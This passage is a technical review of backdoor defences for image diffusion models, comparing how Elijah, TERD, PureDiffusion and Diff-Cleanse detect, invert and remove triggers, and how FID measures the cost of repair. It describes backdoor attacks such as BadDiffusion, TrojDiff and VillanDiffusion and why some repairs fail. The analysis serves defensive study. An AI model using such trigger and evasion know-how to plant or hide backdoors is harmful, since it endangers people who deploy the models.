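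The thresholds based on clean models avoid this imbalance, but they also did poorly in TERD's rerun. They correctly classified 50 to 68 percent of clean models and 22 to 58 percent of backdoored ones. A threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate should clear about 95 percent of clean models if they resemble the ones used to set it. Either the clean test models must have differed from those models, or Mo and colleagues must have set the threshold another way.

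The attacks differed too. Mo and colleagues ran VillanDiffusion on EDM, which is not among the three types of model in Elijah's paper, and they kept Elijah's original settings. For TrojDiff, they used two triggers with three kinds of target. Two of those kinds are classes, so four of the six settings violate the assumption behind the uniformity score. An and colleagues measured attack success by the distance to one target image, so their TrojDiff models presumably had single-image targets.

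Class targets can't explain the whole disagreement, because BadDiffusion has none. They should also make Elijah miss backdoors, but in TERD's rerun, Elijah's random forest caught every backdoored TrojDiff model and misclassified clean ones.

The rerun by Jiang and colleagues is closer to the original experiment because it used the same kind of random forest and many of the same models and samplers. It matched the original results for BadDiffusion, for TrojDiff with single-image targets and for two of the four groups of VillanDiffusion models. In the other two groups, accuracy was 62 percent for deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10 and 50 percent for latent diffusion models, while An and colleagues report 100 percent for both. Where detection failed, Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah's two numbers barely differed between clean and backdoored models, as one would expect from triggers that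 rarely or never produced the target.

Surprisingly, detection sometimes succeeded even when trigger inversion failed. For VillanDiffusion on CelebA-HQ with deterministic samplers, none of Elijah's inverted triggers produced the target, yet the random forest classified every model correctly. It must have used some other difference between the images, which could come from a side effect of the backdoor or from how the researchers obtained their models. They took some models from Hugging Face and trained others themselves, and a classifier can learn such a difference if it coincides with the presence of a backdoor. A fairer test would give the clean models the same fine-tuning as the backdoored ones, without the trigger.

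TERD's perfect results have had only a partial confirmation. Truong and Le tested all three methods on the attacks' default triggers and on their own hard-to-invert ones. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method caught:

| Attack | Elijah, default | TERD, default | PureDiffusion, default | Elijah, difficult | TERD, difficult | PureDiffusion, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
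| BadDiffusion | 89% | 96% | 100% | 25% | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% | 93% | 100% | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% | 89% | 100% | 8% | 6% | 76% |

On default triggers, TERD detected most backdoors and correctly identified at least 96 percent of clean models as clean, which roughly supports the original paper. On difficult triggers, it missed most BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion backdoors. PureDiffusion did much better, although it missed about a quarter of the difficult VillanDiffusion backdoors.

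The results on clean models show roughly how stable these figures are. A clean model has no trigger, so its results should be the same whether they are reported with the default triggers or the difficult ones. Yet under VillanDiffusion, TERD cleared 96 percent of clean models in one set and 86 percent in the other. This ten-point difference must come from the random start of the search, the choice of clean models or the threshold. A gap of that size between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but TERD's drop from 96 to 12 percent on BadDiffusion is far too large to explain this way.

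A comparison by researchers without a competing detector would help. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers nine attacks and four defences in a common framework. The attacks include all three discussed here, and the defences include Elijah and TERD. The benchmark uses TERD to screen noise inputs but classes Elijah as a method for removing backdoors. The other two defences are for text-to-image models, and neither Diff-Cleanse nor PureDiffusion is included.

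## How is the backdoor erased once a trigger is in hand?

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model or use Elijah or Diff-Cleanse to repair it. Elijah retrains the network so that the inverted trigger τ no longer changes its predictions. Diff-Cleanse removes the channels that respond to τ and then retrains the remaining network.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails

The simplest repair, which needs no trigger, is to continue training on clean images in the hope that this removes the backdoor. An and colleagues tried this on three BadDiffusion models with 10 percent of the clean training data, but ASR stayed close to 1. Elijah's repair reduced it to 0 within five passes through the data.

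The failure occurs because each training update corrects the network's errors on the current batch, and noisy versions of clean images don't contain the trigger, so none of the corrections targets triggered inputs. The corrections are also small, because a backdoored network already predicts the noise in these images well.

### Elijah's three losses

Elijah gives the network a new correct answer for triggered noise. The obvious choice is the network's own prediction for the same noise without the trigger, which means minimising the distance between M_θ(ε + τ) and M_θ(ε), where M_θ is the network under repair. But both predictions change during training, so the network could also close the gap by treating clean noise as if it were triggered. An and colleagues therefore copy the backdoored network before the repair starts, freeze the copy's weights, and use its predictions for clean noise as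 a fixed reference. With M_f as the frozen copy, the first loss is

L_rb = E ‖ M_θ(ε + τ, T) − M_f(ε, T) ‖

The second loss keeps the network's response to clean noise where it was:

L_mc = E ‖ M_θ(ε, T) − M_f(ε, T) ‖

The third loss, L_dm, is the ordinary training loss on clean images at random timesteps. Elijah minimises the unweighted sum of the three losses. The frozen copy still has its backdoor, but it receives only clean noise, so the trigger doesn't affect its outputs.

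The first two losses need no images. On their own, they make up the short repair mentioned earlier, which disabled the attacker's trigger in 20 updates, but a new search then found another trigger. Neither loss involves the target, so the weights that generate it at later steps can remain, and a different pattern can still activate them.

More updates might disable the other patterns too, but An and colleagues expected a long repair to damage normal images. The third loss limits that damage, so the other two can be applied for more updates. The fine-tuning baseline shows that the third loss alone doesn't remove the backdoor. After the full repair, An and colleagues measured ASR with the attacker's trigger but reported no new search for other triggers that still worked. Such a search had exposed the weakness of the shorter repair, so it would have been the natural test of the longer one.

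### What the repaired network does with the trigger

Elijah's repair does not restore the network to what it would have been without the attack. The table shows the difference in the first predictions of three idealised networks from the earlier sections: a clean network, a BadDiffusion network and one that satisfies L_rb exactly. The last column gives the pattern's weight in the image after one step of the standard 1000-step sampler.

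| Network | Prediction for ε + τ at step T | Weight of τ after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | ε + τ | 0.990 |
| BadDiffusion backdoor | ε + τ/2 | 1.000 |
| Repaired with Elijah | ε | 1.010 |

The repair moves the network's prediction away from what a clean network would predict. A clean network slowly removes the trigger pattern as if it were noise, whereas the repaired network learns to ignore the pattern and leaves it in the image. A loss that aimed for clean behaviour would use M_f(ε, T) + τ as its reference.

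The last column also shows how little the first step changes. If the repaired network ignored the trigger only at step T, the next step would receive an image with the trigger at 101 percent of its usual strength, and the backdoor would almost certainly work. The repair can therefore succeed only if what the network learns at step T carries over to later steps. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step and takes the step number as an extra input. However, L_rb does not control how far the change spreads, and L_dm covers all the steps but only for clean images.

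For two of the attacks, the first step contains even less for L_rb to correct:

- TrojDiff's network already leaves the trigger out of its prediction. What remains for L_rb to change is mostly the scale of the noise.
- VillanDiffusion's network, if the attacker built the backdoor for deterministic samplers, ideally gives the same first prediction as a clean network. A reference of M_f(ε, T) + τ would therefore leave it unchanged. Elijah's reference at least forces a change, though away from clean behaviour.

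An and colleagues report complete removal in both cases. If so, the repair disrupts the backdoor in some way the loss doesn't describe, such as by damaging features the network uses to recognise the trigger at every step.

### Training images from the suspect model itself

Defences for classifiers usually assume that the defender has some real clean images for retraining, but a suspect diffusion model can generate clean images itself. Ordinary noise almost never resembles a trigger, so images generated from it should not contain the backdoor's target.

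An and colleagues compared repairs using real images with repairs using the same number of generated ones on three BadDiffusion models, and the attack success rate (ASR) curves coincided. Jiang and colleagues made the same comparison for Diff-Cleanse on one VillanDiffusion model and one TrojDiff model, and found no significant difference. They used generated images for all their main repairs, with 6,000 for each CIFAR-10 or CelebA model and 3,000 for each CelebA-HQ model.

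### Diff-Cleanse: finding the channels to remove

In Diff-Cleanse, Jiang and colleagues assume that a backdoor depends on a small number of channels. They look for channels that matter a lot when the trigger is present and little when it is absent.

Testing the channels one by one, by deleting each in turn and measuring the loss again, would be slow. Diff-Cleanse estimates the result from gradients instead. Suppose a weight has the value θ and the loss has the gradient g with respect to it. By a first-order Taylor expansion, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −θg. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3 therefore has an importance of 0.6. A channel's importance is the sum over its weights:

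I = Σ_k | θ_k · Σ_t g_k,t |

Here k runs over the channel's weights and t over the denoising steps. One backward pass per step gives the gradients for every channel at once. The estimate is rough because a Taylor expansion is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a whole channel is a large one.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 clean images and add noise to them in the normal way. Compute the noise-prediction loss and its gradients, which give each channel's clean importance, I_c.
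2. Build triggered versions of the same images by also adding τ. Compute the loss and gradients again to get the triggered importance, I_b.
3. Rank the channels in each layer by I_b − I_c, and remove the top 1 to 2 percent.
4. Fine-tune the smaller network on clean images.

The subtraction in step 3 protects channels that the model needs for normal images. If a channel has an importance of 1.0 with the trigger and 0.9 without it, the difference is only 0.1, so the channel stays. A channel that scores 0.8 with the trigger and 0.1 without it is removed first, even though its score with the trigger is lower.

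The defender has to guess two things in step 2, the target image and the amount of trigger at each step. Diff-Cleanse uses a clean image in place of the target and increases the trigger's weight linearly from 0.0002 to 1. Neither guess affects the result much, because Jiang and colleagues accumulate gradients only over steps above 950. At those steps, the image's weight is at most 0.01 and the trigger's is at least 0.95, compared with 0.99 in BadDiffusion. When they varied this cut-off on one model per attack, pruning removed the backdoor every time. They conclude that the same channels respond to the trigger throughout denoising.

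The first convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues examined have 128 channels each, so 1 to 2 percent of such a layer is only one to three channels. Pruning defences for classifiers usually concentrate on the deepest layers. Jiang and colleagues found that this made the right share of channels to prune vary widely between attacks, so Diff-Cleanse prunes every layer.

Fine-tuning lasts for 40 passes through the generated images, or about 1,900 updates for a CIFAR-10 model. The loss combines the ordinary training loss with a second term that makes the pruned network's predictions match those of the unpruned network on clean images with added noise. This term serves the same purpose as Elijah's frozen copy, but it covers all the denoising steps instead of just the first. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, ASR fell by the same amount with and without the term, but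 normal images were better with it.

### Pruning without the trigger, and zeroing without removal

Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning, Fang, Ma and Wang's method for shrinking diffusion models. Diff-Pruning removes the channels that contribute least to normal images and doesn't use a trigger. It can also remove a backdoor, but only by cutting many more channels from each layer, 13 percent for DDPM and NCSN models trained on CIFAR-10, 7 percent for DDPM models of faces, and 5 percent for latent diffusion models. (The paper's main text gives a range of 7 to 13 percent, which leaves out the latent models.) Using the inverted trigger therefore reduces the pruning needed by a factor of about 2.5 to 13.

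They also tried setting the trigger-sensitive channels to zero while leaving them in the network. On a BadDiffusion model, this made the backdoor worse, because the target began to appear even in images generated from ordinary noise. Perhaps the zeroed channels had helped the network distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise, while the channels that produce the target were still intact.

Jiang and colleagues report that backdoors tend to re-emerge when fine-tuning follows unstructured pruning, which sets weights to zero without changing the network's shape. A likely reason is that zeroed weights remain trainable, and the surrounding weights, which the attacker trained to work with them, may push them back towards their old roles during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't restore a deleted channel's weights because they are no longer in the network.

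### How would a defender choose the pruning share?

For each experiment, Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest share of channels whose pruning eliminated the backdoor. They could check whether the backdoor was gone because they had the attacker's trigger and target. A defender has neither, so the published shares are the best choices in hindsight.

The easiest substitute is to prune a fixed share. Diff-Cleanse never needed more than 2 percent on any model tested, so a defender could always prune 2 percent, or slightly more for safety, and accept some unnecessary damage. A fixed share is less practical for Diff-Pruning, which needed 5 to 13 percent.

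A defender could also prune in small steps and test the model with the inverted trigger after each one, stopping when the triggered images are as varied as normal ones. This test can mislead because the inverted trigger and the attacker's trigger are different patterns, and one can fail while the other still works, as the second trigger in Elijah's 20-update experiment shows.

Running trigger inversion again on the pruned model is a stricter test, because it searches for any pattern that still activates the backdoor. The search takes minutes on CIFAR-10, so a defender could repeat it from several random starting points. Finding nothing would still not prove that the backdoor is gone, and it means little where the search is unreliable, as Elijah's was on VillanDiffusion in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

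### How much of the backdoor remains

Both papers report the change in ASR when they test the repaired model with the attacker's real trigger:

| Attack and model | Elijah | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CelebA-HQ | – | −0.93 |
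| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| TrojDiff, CelebA, DDPM sampler | – | −0.89 |
| TrojDiff, CelebA, DDIM sampler | – | −0.78 |

The two columns probably measure different things, so Elijah's slightly better figures may not reflect a better repair. An and colleagues report relative changes, so −0.96 means that 4 percent of the original ASR remains. Jiang and colleagues appear to report plain differences, so −0.96 could mean that repair cut ASR from 96 percent to zero. Their results for Diff-Pruning support this reading. Its ASR changes match those of Diff-Cleanse in all ten rows, which is most easily explained if both methods reduced ASR to its minimum and the figures mostly reflect how well the attack worked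 before repair.

Elijah's repair also worked when An and colleagues varied the attack. ASR fell to zero for TrojDiff triggers from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels, for BadDiffusion poison rates from 5 to 90 percent, and for VillanDiffusion with each of eleven samplers. They also report that the repair completely removed the backdoor from a BadDiffusion model used to fill in missing parts of images.

### Why a perfect repair can leave ASR above zero

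When the target is a class of images, even a clean model produces some images in that class. About one in ten images from a clean CIFAR-10 model shows a horse, so a perfect repair leaves ASR at about 10 percent for a horse target. Chen and colleagues' horse attack worked 84.7 percent of the time with the DDPM sampler, so a perfect repair would lower its ASR by about 75 percentage points.

The TrojDiff rows for Diff-Cleanse average over models with three kinds of target: a single image, a class inside the training data (horses) and a class outside it. If the three kinds count equally and perfect repair lowers ASR by 100 points for the single-image and outside-class targets, the average drop is about 92 points, close to the reported 0.91 for CIFAR-10 with DDIM. But the reported 1.00 for DDPM is higher than the floor on the horse models' ASR allows. Either that average leaves out the horse models,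 or the repaired models stopped drawing horses, which would itself be damage.

The 0.78 for CelebA with DDIM has the opposite problem. If the inside-class attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time before repair, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, perfect repair could give this average only if the classifier labeled 61 percent of normal faces as smiling, heavily made up and open-mouthed. That is implausible, even for a classifier that is only 80 percent accurate.

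Part of the gap may come from the outside class, the handwritten digit 7. Jiang and colleagues identify matches with a classifier trained on digits, which has to label every picture as some digit, even a face. If it labels many faces as 7, the baseline match rate for that class is also well above zero. Otherwise, either the attacks were weaker to begin with or some of the backdoor survived. Running the same classifier on images generated without the trigger would show whether any of the backdoor survived, because a complete repair should make the match rates with and without the trigger equal.

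### An independent test of Elijah's repair

Lin and colleagues reran Elijah's repair for their benchmark and were less impressed, describing its performance as limited. They measured the rise in the average MSE between the triggered images and the target, so a larger number means a better repair:

| Attack | Rise in MSE after repair |
|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.34 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.13 |
| TrojDiff | 0.04 |
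| InviBackdoor | 0.00 |

These figures should be compared with the MSE when the backdoor doesn't work at all. Another of their experiments suggests a value of about 0.36, which was the MSE for a cat target with the DDIM sampler, where BadDiffusion largely fails. A rise of 0.34 is therefore close to complete removal, which agrees with An and colleagues.

The result for VillanDiffusion is harder to reconcile with theirs. If the same reference applies, and every triggered image is either a copy of the target or an ordinary picture, a rise of 0.13 in average MSE means that only about a third of the images changed from copies to ordinary pictures. But the same rise could also come from a moderate change in every image, and ASR might then be zero because the usual criterion for matching the target is strict.

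Before repair, the benchmark's TrojDiff model had an MSE of about 0.07, hundreds of times higher than Chen and colleagues reported for the original attack, so its backdoor may not have been working properly. The small rise would also be expected if L_rb has little to correct in a TrojDiff network. The repair failed most clearly on InviBackdoor, which uses triggers designed to be invisible, because it did not measurably change the triggered images.

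### Passing on a trigger from TERD or PureDiffusion

Mo and colleagues use TERD only to flag models and filter inputs, and PureDiffusion stops at detection. In their 2024 paper, Truong and Le mention removal as an optional third stage after inversion and detection, for users who don't want to discard the model, but they don't develop a removal method.

Either method could supply the trigger for a repair, because Elijah's losses and Diff-Cleanse's importance scores can both be computed for any pattern τ. The defender would also need clean images, which the model can generate, and a way to check the result.

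TERD has an advantage against TrojDiff because it estimates the blending factor γ along with the trigger. A repair could then use γε + τ as its triggered input, which is what a TrojDiff network learned to respond to, instead of full-strength noise. PureDiffusion does better on difficult triggers, where Elijah's search often fails. Better reconstructions would probably help Elijah's repair more than Diff-Cleanse's, which worked even with weak ones.

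Two repair methods from 2025 are designed for triggers in the text prompt, not the starting noise. *Sealing The Backdoor* removes these triggers by knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* isolates and suppresses them without retraining the whole model.

### Does the backdoor come back?

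A start-up that repairs a downloaded model will often then fine-tune it on its own images. This could revive a backdoor that the repair had only suppressed, as Jiang and colleagues observed after unstructured pruning.

Diff-Cleanse has passed a modest version of this test. After pruning, it fine-tunes the model on clean images only. The ASR of a CIFAR-10 model was still low after roughly 1,900 of these updates, so they did not bring the backdoor back. However, those images came from the model itself, and the start-up's own images might change the network more.

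There is no comparable evidence for Elijah, which repairs the model by training on clean images and the inverted trigger at the same time. The loss that suppresses the trigger is active until the last update, so the published ASR doesn't show what happens when training continues without it. One could test this by repairing a model, fine-tuning it on new clean images for as long as a typical user would, and then trying both the attacker's trigger and any trigger found by a new search.

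## What does repair cost in image quality, and how is that measured?

To measure how much a repair harms a diffusion model's image quality, researchers can generate thousands of images without the trigger and check whether, as a group, they resemble real ones. The Elijah and Diff-Cleanse papers both use FID for this. For an image classifier, the harm can be measured as the drop in clean accuracy, which is the share of labelled test images that the model labels correctly. A diffusion model has no clean accuracy because its input is random noise, and no particular picture is the correct answer to a particular noise sample. *CADMA* (2026), a proposal for evaluating image generators, draws the same contrast.

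### How FID compares two sets of images

Computing FID takes three steps:

1. Run every real and generated image through Inception-v3, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, and record 2,048 numbers (features) from one of its last layers.
2. For each set of images, compute the mean of the features and their covariance, which describes how they vary together.
3. Treat each set as a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two distributions.

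The formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} )

where μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a standard deviation of 2. A model with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25. So does a model with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, whose only fault is that its images vary too little.

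### Why the number of images matters

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them raise FID on average. Chong and Forsyth showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) that the excess is roughly K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. In one of their tests, two networks with the same architecture swapped ranks as N grew.

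Repeating the measurement with a second batch of the same size doesn't reveal the excess, because the new score would be too high by nearly the same amount. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for Gaussian features, the excess can grow with the square of the number of features, while the random variation between measurements stays much smaller.

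*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the excess by treating random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs as the output of a perfect generator. The FID against all 1.2 million photographs was 4.13 for a subset of 10,000, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Multiplying each FID by the size of its subset gives 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500. The product barely changes, as Chong and Forsyth's rule predicts for a generator whose true FID is zero. By the same rule, a perfect generator would score about 20 with 2,048 images.

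Elijah used 2,048 images to compute each FID, while Diff-Cleanse used 10,000. The smaller sample saved a lot of time, since generating 2,048 small images with one NCSN model took more than two hours. Elijah argues that the trend is still visible if the sample size is the same before and after repair.

Measuring FID on a small sample probably gives the right direction of change, but it makes the percentage change look smaller. Suppose repair raises the true FID from 14 to 17, an increase of 21 percent. If the small sample adds 20 to both figures, FID appears to rise from 34 to 37, or 9 percent.

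Researchers can remove most of the excess without generating more images. They compute FID on subsets of different sizes and extrapolate to an infinite number. With the ImageNet figures for 10,000 and 30,000 photographs, the extrapolation gives

(30,000 × 1.37 − 10,000 × 4.13) / 20,000 = −0.01

which is zero for practical purposes, as it should be. The 2026 paper on FID estimation refines this method so that 10,000 images give about the same accuracy as 50,000 did with the original version.

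### Elijah's cost

An and colleagues report the change in FID relative to the backdoored model, so 0.10 means that FID rose by 10 percent:

| Attack and model | Relative change in FID |
|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 0.10 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | 0.04 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, CelebA-HQ | −0.31 |
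| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.03 |

The average FID increase of 3 percent depends heavily on the latent model, whose FID fell by 31 percent. Without that model, the average increase is 8.5 percent.

FID probably fell because the attack had damaged the latent model and the clean training in Elijah's repair undid some of that damage. If the attack had raised FID by 45 percent, which is within the range that Chou and colleagues reported for VillanDiffusion on CelebA-HQ, a 31 percent fall would return it to its original value. In that case, the −0.31 would reflect the poor state of the backdoored model, and other owners could not expect a similar gain.

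An and colleagues attribute the larger increases to the size of the CelebA-HQ model and to some models' sensitivity to training on small datasets. The last row combines eleven samplers. FID rose by 25 percent with two of them, by 14 percent with DDIM and by 15 percent with each of the other eight. Those eight all solve the same differential equation, so they should produce nearly the same images from the same starting noise, and their matching results are little more evidence than a result from one of them.

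Results also vary between individual models. An and colleagues repaired seven BadDiffusion models with poison rates from 5 to 90 percent. FID fell in four of them, and the changes ranged from −11 to +20 percent, with no trend across poison rates. Random sampling explains little of this variation. For another generator trained on CIFAR-10, Chong and Forsyth found that FID varied by only about 0.05 points between batches of 50,000 images, which suggests a few tenths of a point for batches of 2,048. Most of the variation must therefore come from the models and their repairs, so someone repairing a single model could see anything from a slight improvement to a 20 percent increase in FID.

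### Diff-Cleanse's cost

Jiang and colleagues compare Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning, which removes the channels that matter least for normal images:

| Attack and model | Change in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Change in FID, Diff-Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 3.50 | 8.37 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 3.14 | 8.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | 4.38 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CelebA-HQ | 3.99 | 6.82 |
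| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 3.62 | 7.89 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, CelebA-HQ | 3.83 | 6.45 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | 4.05 | 6.44 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | 2.84 | 8.49 |
| TrojDiff, CelebA, DDPM sampler | 3.16 | 5.51 |
| TrojDiff, CelebA, DDIM sampler | 3.95 | 7.02 |

The figures have no stated unit, but they must be FID points. If they were ratios like Elijah's, 3.50 would mean a 350 percent rise, taking a model from an FID of 18 to 81. The largest Diff-Pruning figure would take it to 171. Images that bad would be obviously damaged, but Jiang and colleagues describe the repaired models' normal output as unaffected.

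Diff-Cleanse raises FID by 3.5 points on average and Diff-Pruning by 6.9, so using the inverted trigger to choose the channels roughly halves the increase. In a separate test on some of the models, FID rose by an average of 5.3 points when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned with the ordinary training loss alone and by 3.4 with Diff-Cleanse's full loss.

That test also roughly shows how much the results depend on the choice of models. For four of its eight groups, the new figure with the full loss differs from the table's by about 0.8 to 1.0 points. Differences of that size between rows mean little, but the average gap between the two pruning methods is several times larger.

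Some of Diff-Cleanse's loss in image quality may come from fine-tuning rather than pruning. On BadDiffusion's CIFAR-10 models, Diff-Pruning removed at least six times as many channels as Diff-Cleanse but raised FID only 2.4 times as much. Forty passes through a few thousand images could add a fixed amount to FID in both methods. Alternatively, the channels that respond to the trigger may matter more for normal images than the ones Diff-Pruning selects. Fine-tuning an unpruned copy of the model in the same way would help distinguish between these explanations.

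### Which repair costs less?

Comparing the two papers requires converting points into percentages, and the percentage depends on the starting FID. A rise of 3.5 points is about 19 percent if the backdoored model has an FID of 18, but 39 percent if it has an FID of 9. Jiang and colleagues' main results list only the changes in FID, so readers can't convert them for each model.

At a starting FID of 18, Elijah's average of 8.5 percent without the latent model is 1.5 points, less than half of Diff-Cleanse's 3.5. But the different sample sizes could explain most of the gap. If the excess on CIFAR-10 is similar to that on ImageNet, a model that scores 18 with 10,000 images would score about 34 with 2,048, and Elijah's 8.5 percent would be 2.9 points. The excess on CIFAR-10 is not negligible. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an FID estimate of about 8.1 with 10,000 CIFAR images, in a comparison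 where the estimate was still falling towards zero as the sample grew.

Several other differences get in the way of a comparison:

- **Models and samplers.** The two groups of researchers repaired different sets of backdoored models. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, Jiang and colleagues varied both the poison rate and the trigger size, and their averages cover combinations that the Elijah paper doesn't include.
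- **The baseline.** Both papers compare the repaired model with the backdoored one. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to repair a model they already use. Someone choosing between repairing a model and downloading a clean one needs a clean model as the baseline, and the answer could differ in either direction, because some attacks worsen FID and others slightly improve it.
- **The software.** *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that different image-resizing functions can lead to vastly different FID scores.

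The published figures therefore don't show which repair preserves quality better. Running both on the same backdoored models and computing FID with the same code and 10,000 or more images would largely resolve that question.

### Does it matter whether the training images are real?

Both repairs can use images generated by the suspect model, which disable the backdoor as well as real images do. However, these images contain the model's errors, and training on them could reinforce those errors and lower image quality. The new training set will also contain few examples of any kind of image that the model rarely generates.

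Neither paper found a clear loss in image quality from training on generated images instead of real ones. An and colleagues found that FID followed a similar trend with both, and Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference.

The two comparisons covered only five models, and FID is not very sensitive to this problem. When a kind of face makes up 0.1 percent of a model's output, a training set of 3,000 generated faces, the number Jiang and colleagues used for CelebA-HQ, would contain about three examples, with a 5 percent chance of containing none. If the repaired model then stopped generating such faces, FID would hardly change.

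### What FID can miss

FID is much less sensitive to the loss of small groups of images because its formula squares differences. If a group makes up a share p of the real images and the model stops generating it, the mean of the features moves by roughly p times the group's distance from the average image. FID squares this shift, so for a group at a distance of 10, losing 10 percent of the images adds about 1 point through the mean, while losing 1 percent adds about 0.01. The covariance part usually shrinks in a similar way. FID would therefore probably rise noticeably if the model lost a whole CIFAR-10 class, but not if it lost a rare dog breed.

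Even when FID rises, it doesn't show what went wrong. Vashist and colleagues emphasise that FID combines realism and variety in one number. In their example of two ImageNet generators, IMM's samples look more varied than BigGAN's, but BigGAN has the better FID. A rise of 3.5 points after repair could mean that the images became blurrier, more alike, or both.

A lower FID can also accompany worse images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, a collection of photographs that often show several objects. More denoising steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a model that scores individual pictures, but made FID worse. Lee and Kim traced two thirds of the increase in FID to a single direction among the 2,048 features. This direction corresponds to simpler compositions, which moved the images further from COCO's cluttered scenes.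 Elijah's 31 percent improvement in FID on the latent model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the faces look better.

Measuring the quality of face images raises a further problem, because Inception-v3 learned its features from ImageNet, whose categories are mostly animals and objects. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier findings that FID underrates diffusion models relative to human judgement on a set of face photographs, and can mislead on datasets unlike ImageNet. Half of the rows in Diff-Cleanse's table are for face models. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that image features often don't follow the Gaussian distribution that FID assumes, and that FID can fail to track gradual improvements.

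One remedy is to report realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to some real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to some generated one. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of generators for microscope images of tissue, reports precision and recall alongside the distance and uses equal sample sizes in its comparisons. Neither repair paper reports precision and recall.

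Precision and recall also have faults. Vashist and colleagues gradually distorted 5,000 photographs until the damage was visible, and both scores stayed at a perfect 1.00. This happened because any image within a certain radius of a real one counts as close to it, and the radius can be large. They propose measuring the distance to the nearest neighbour directly, with the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one measuring realism, and the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one measuring variety. In the distortion test, the realism distance rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. This is promising, but the new measure has not yet been through the kind of simple sanity checks used in *Position* (2025). That paper found that every existing realism and variety metric it tested failed many of them.

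For CIFAR-10, a defender could use a simpler check: run a classifier on the repaired model's normal images and count how many belong to each of the ten classes. Jiang and colleagues already used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98 percent accuracy to measure attack success. With 10,000 images, the measured share of a class that should make up 10 percent would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The check would also show whether models with a horse backdoor still generate horses after repair, which is unclear from the published attack success rates.

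### What filtering costs instead

TERD's input filter doesn't change the model's weights, so images generated from accepted noise have the same quality as before, but the filter may reject clean noise. Mo and colleagues report that it accepted 100.00 percent of 50,000 clean samples. If none were rejected, the true rejection rate is probably below 6 in 100,000, or at most about 60 wrongly rejected inputs a day for a service with a million daily requests. A rejection matters more when a customer supplied the input than when the service drew the noise itself and can draw again.

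A poorly inverted trigger makes the filter miss triggered inputs but doesn't necessarily make it reject clean ones. When Mo and colleagues used only one of TERD's two search stages, the filter still accepted every clean input. Filtering therefore has almost no effect on normal use, but the backdoor remains in the model, so the service has to check inputs for as long as it uses that model.

### How long does it take?

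All the published times are for CIFAR-10 models. Diff-Cleanse's come from a V100 and TERD's from the faster A100:

| Step | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERD, trigger inversion | 11 min | 15 min | 24 min |
| Diff-Cleanse, trigger inversion | 8.4 min | 2.2 min | 5.2 min |
| Diff-Cleanse, pruning | 1 min | 0.9 min | 1 min |
| Diff-Cleanse, fine-tuning | 40 min | 38 min | 43 min |
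| Training from scratch, V100 | 25 h | 18 h | 51 h |
| Training from scratch, A100 | 30 h | 45 h | 54 h |

Diff-Cleanse takes 42 to 50 minutes, or about 2 to 4 percent of the time needed to train the model from scratch. Fine-tuning takes up more than 80 percent of that time. Jiang and colleagues describe the length of fine-tuning as a trade-off between quality and time, so a defender who can spare a few hours might reduce the 3.5-point loss in quality.

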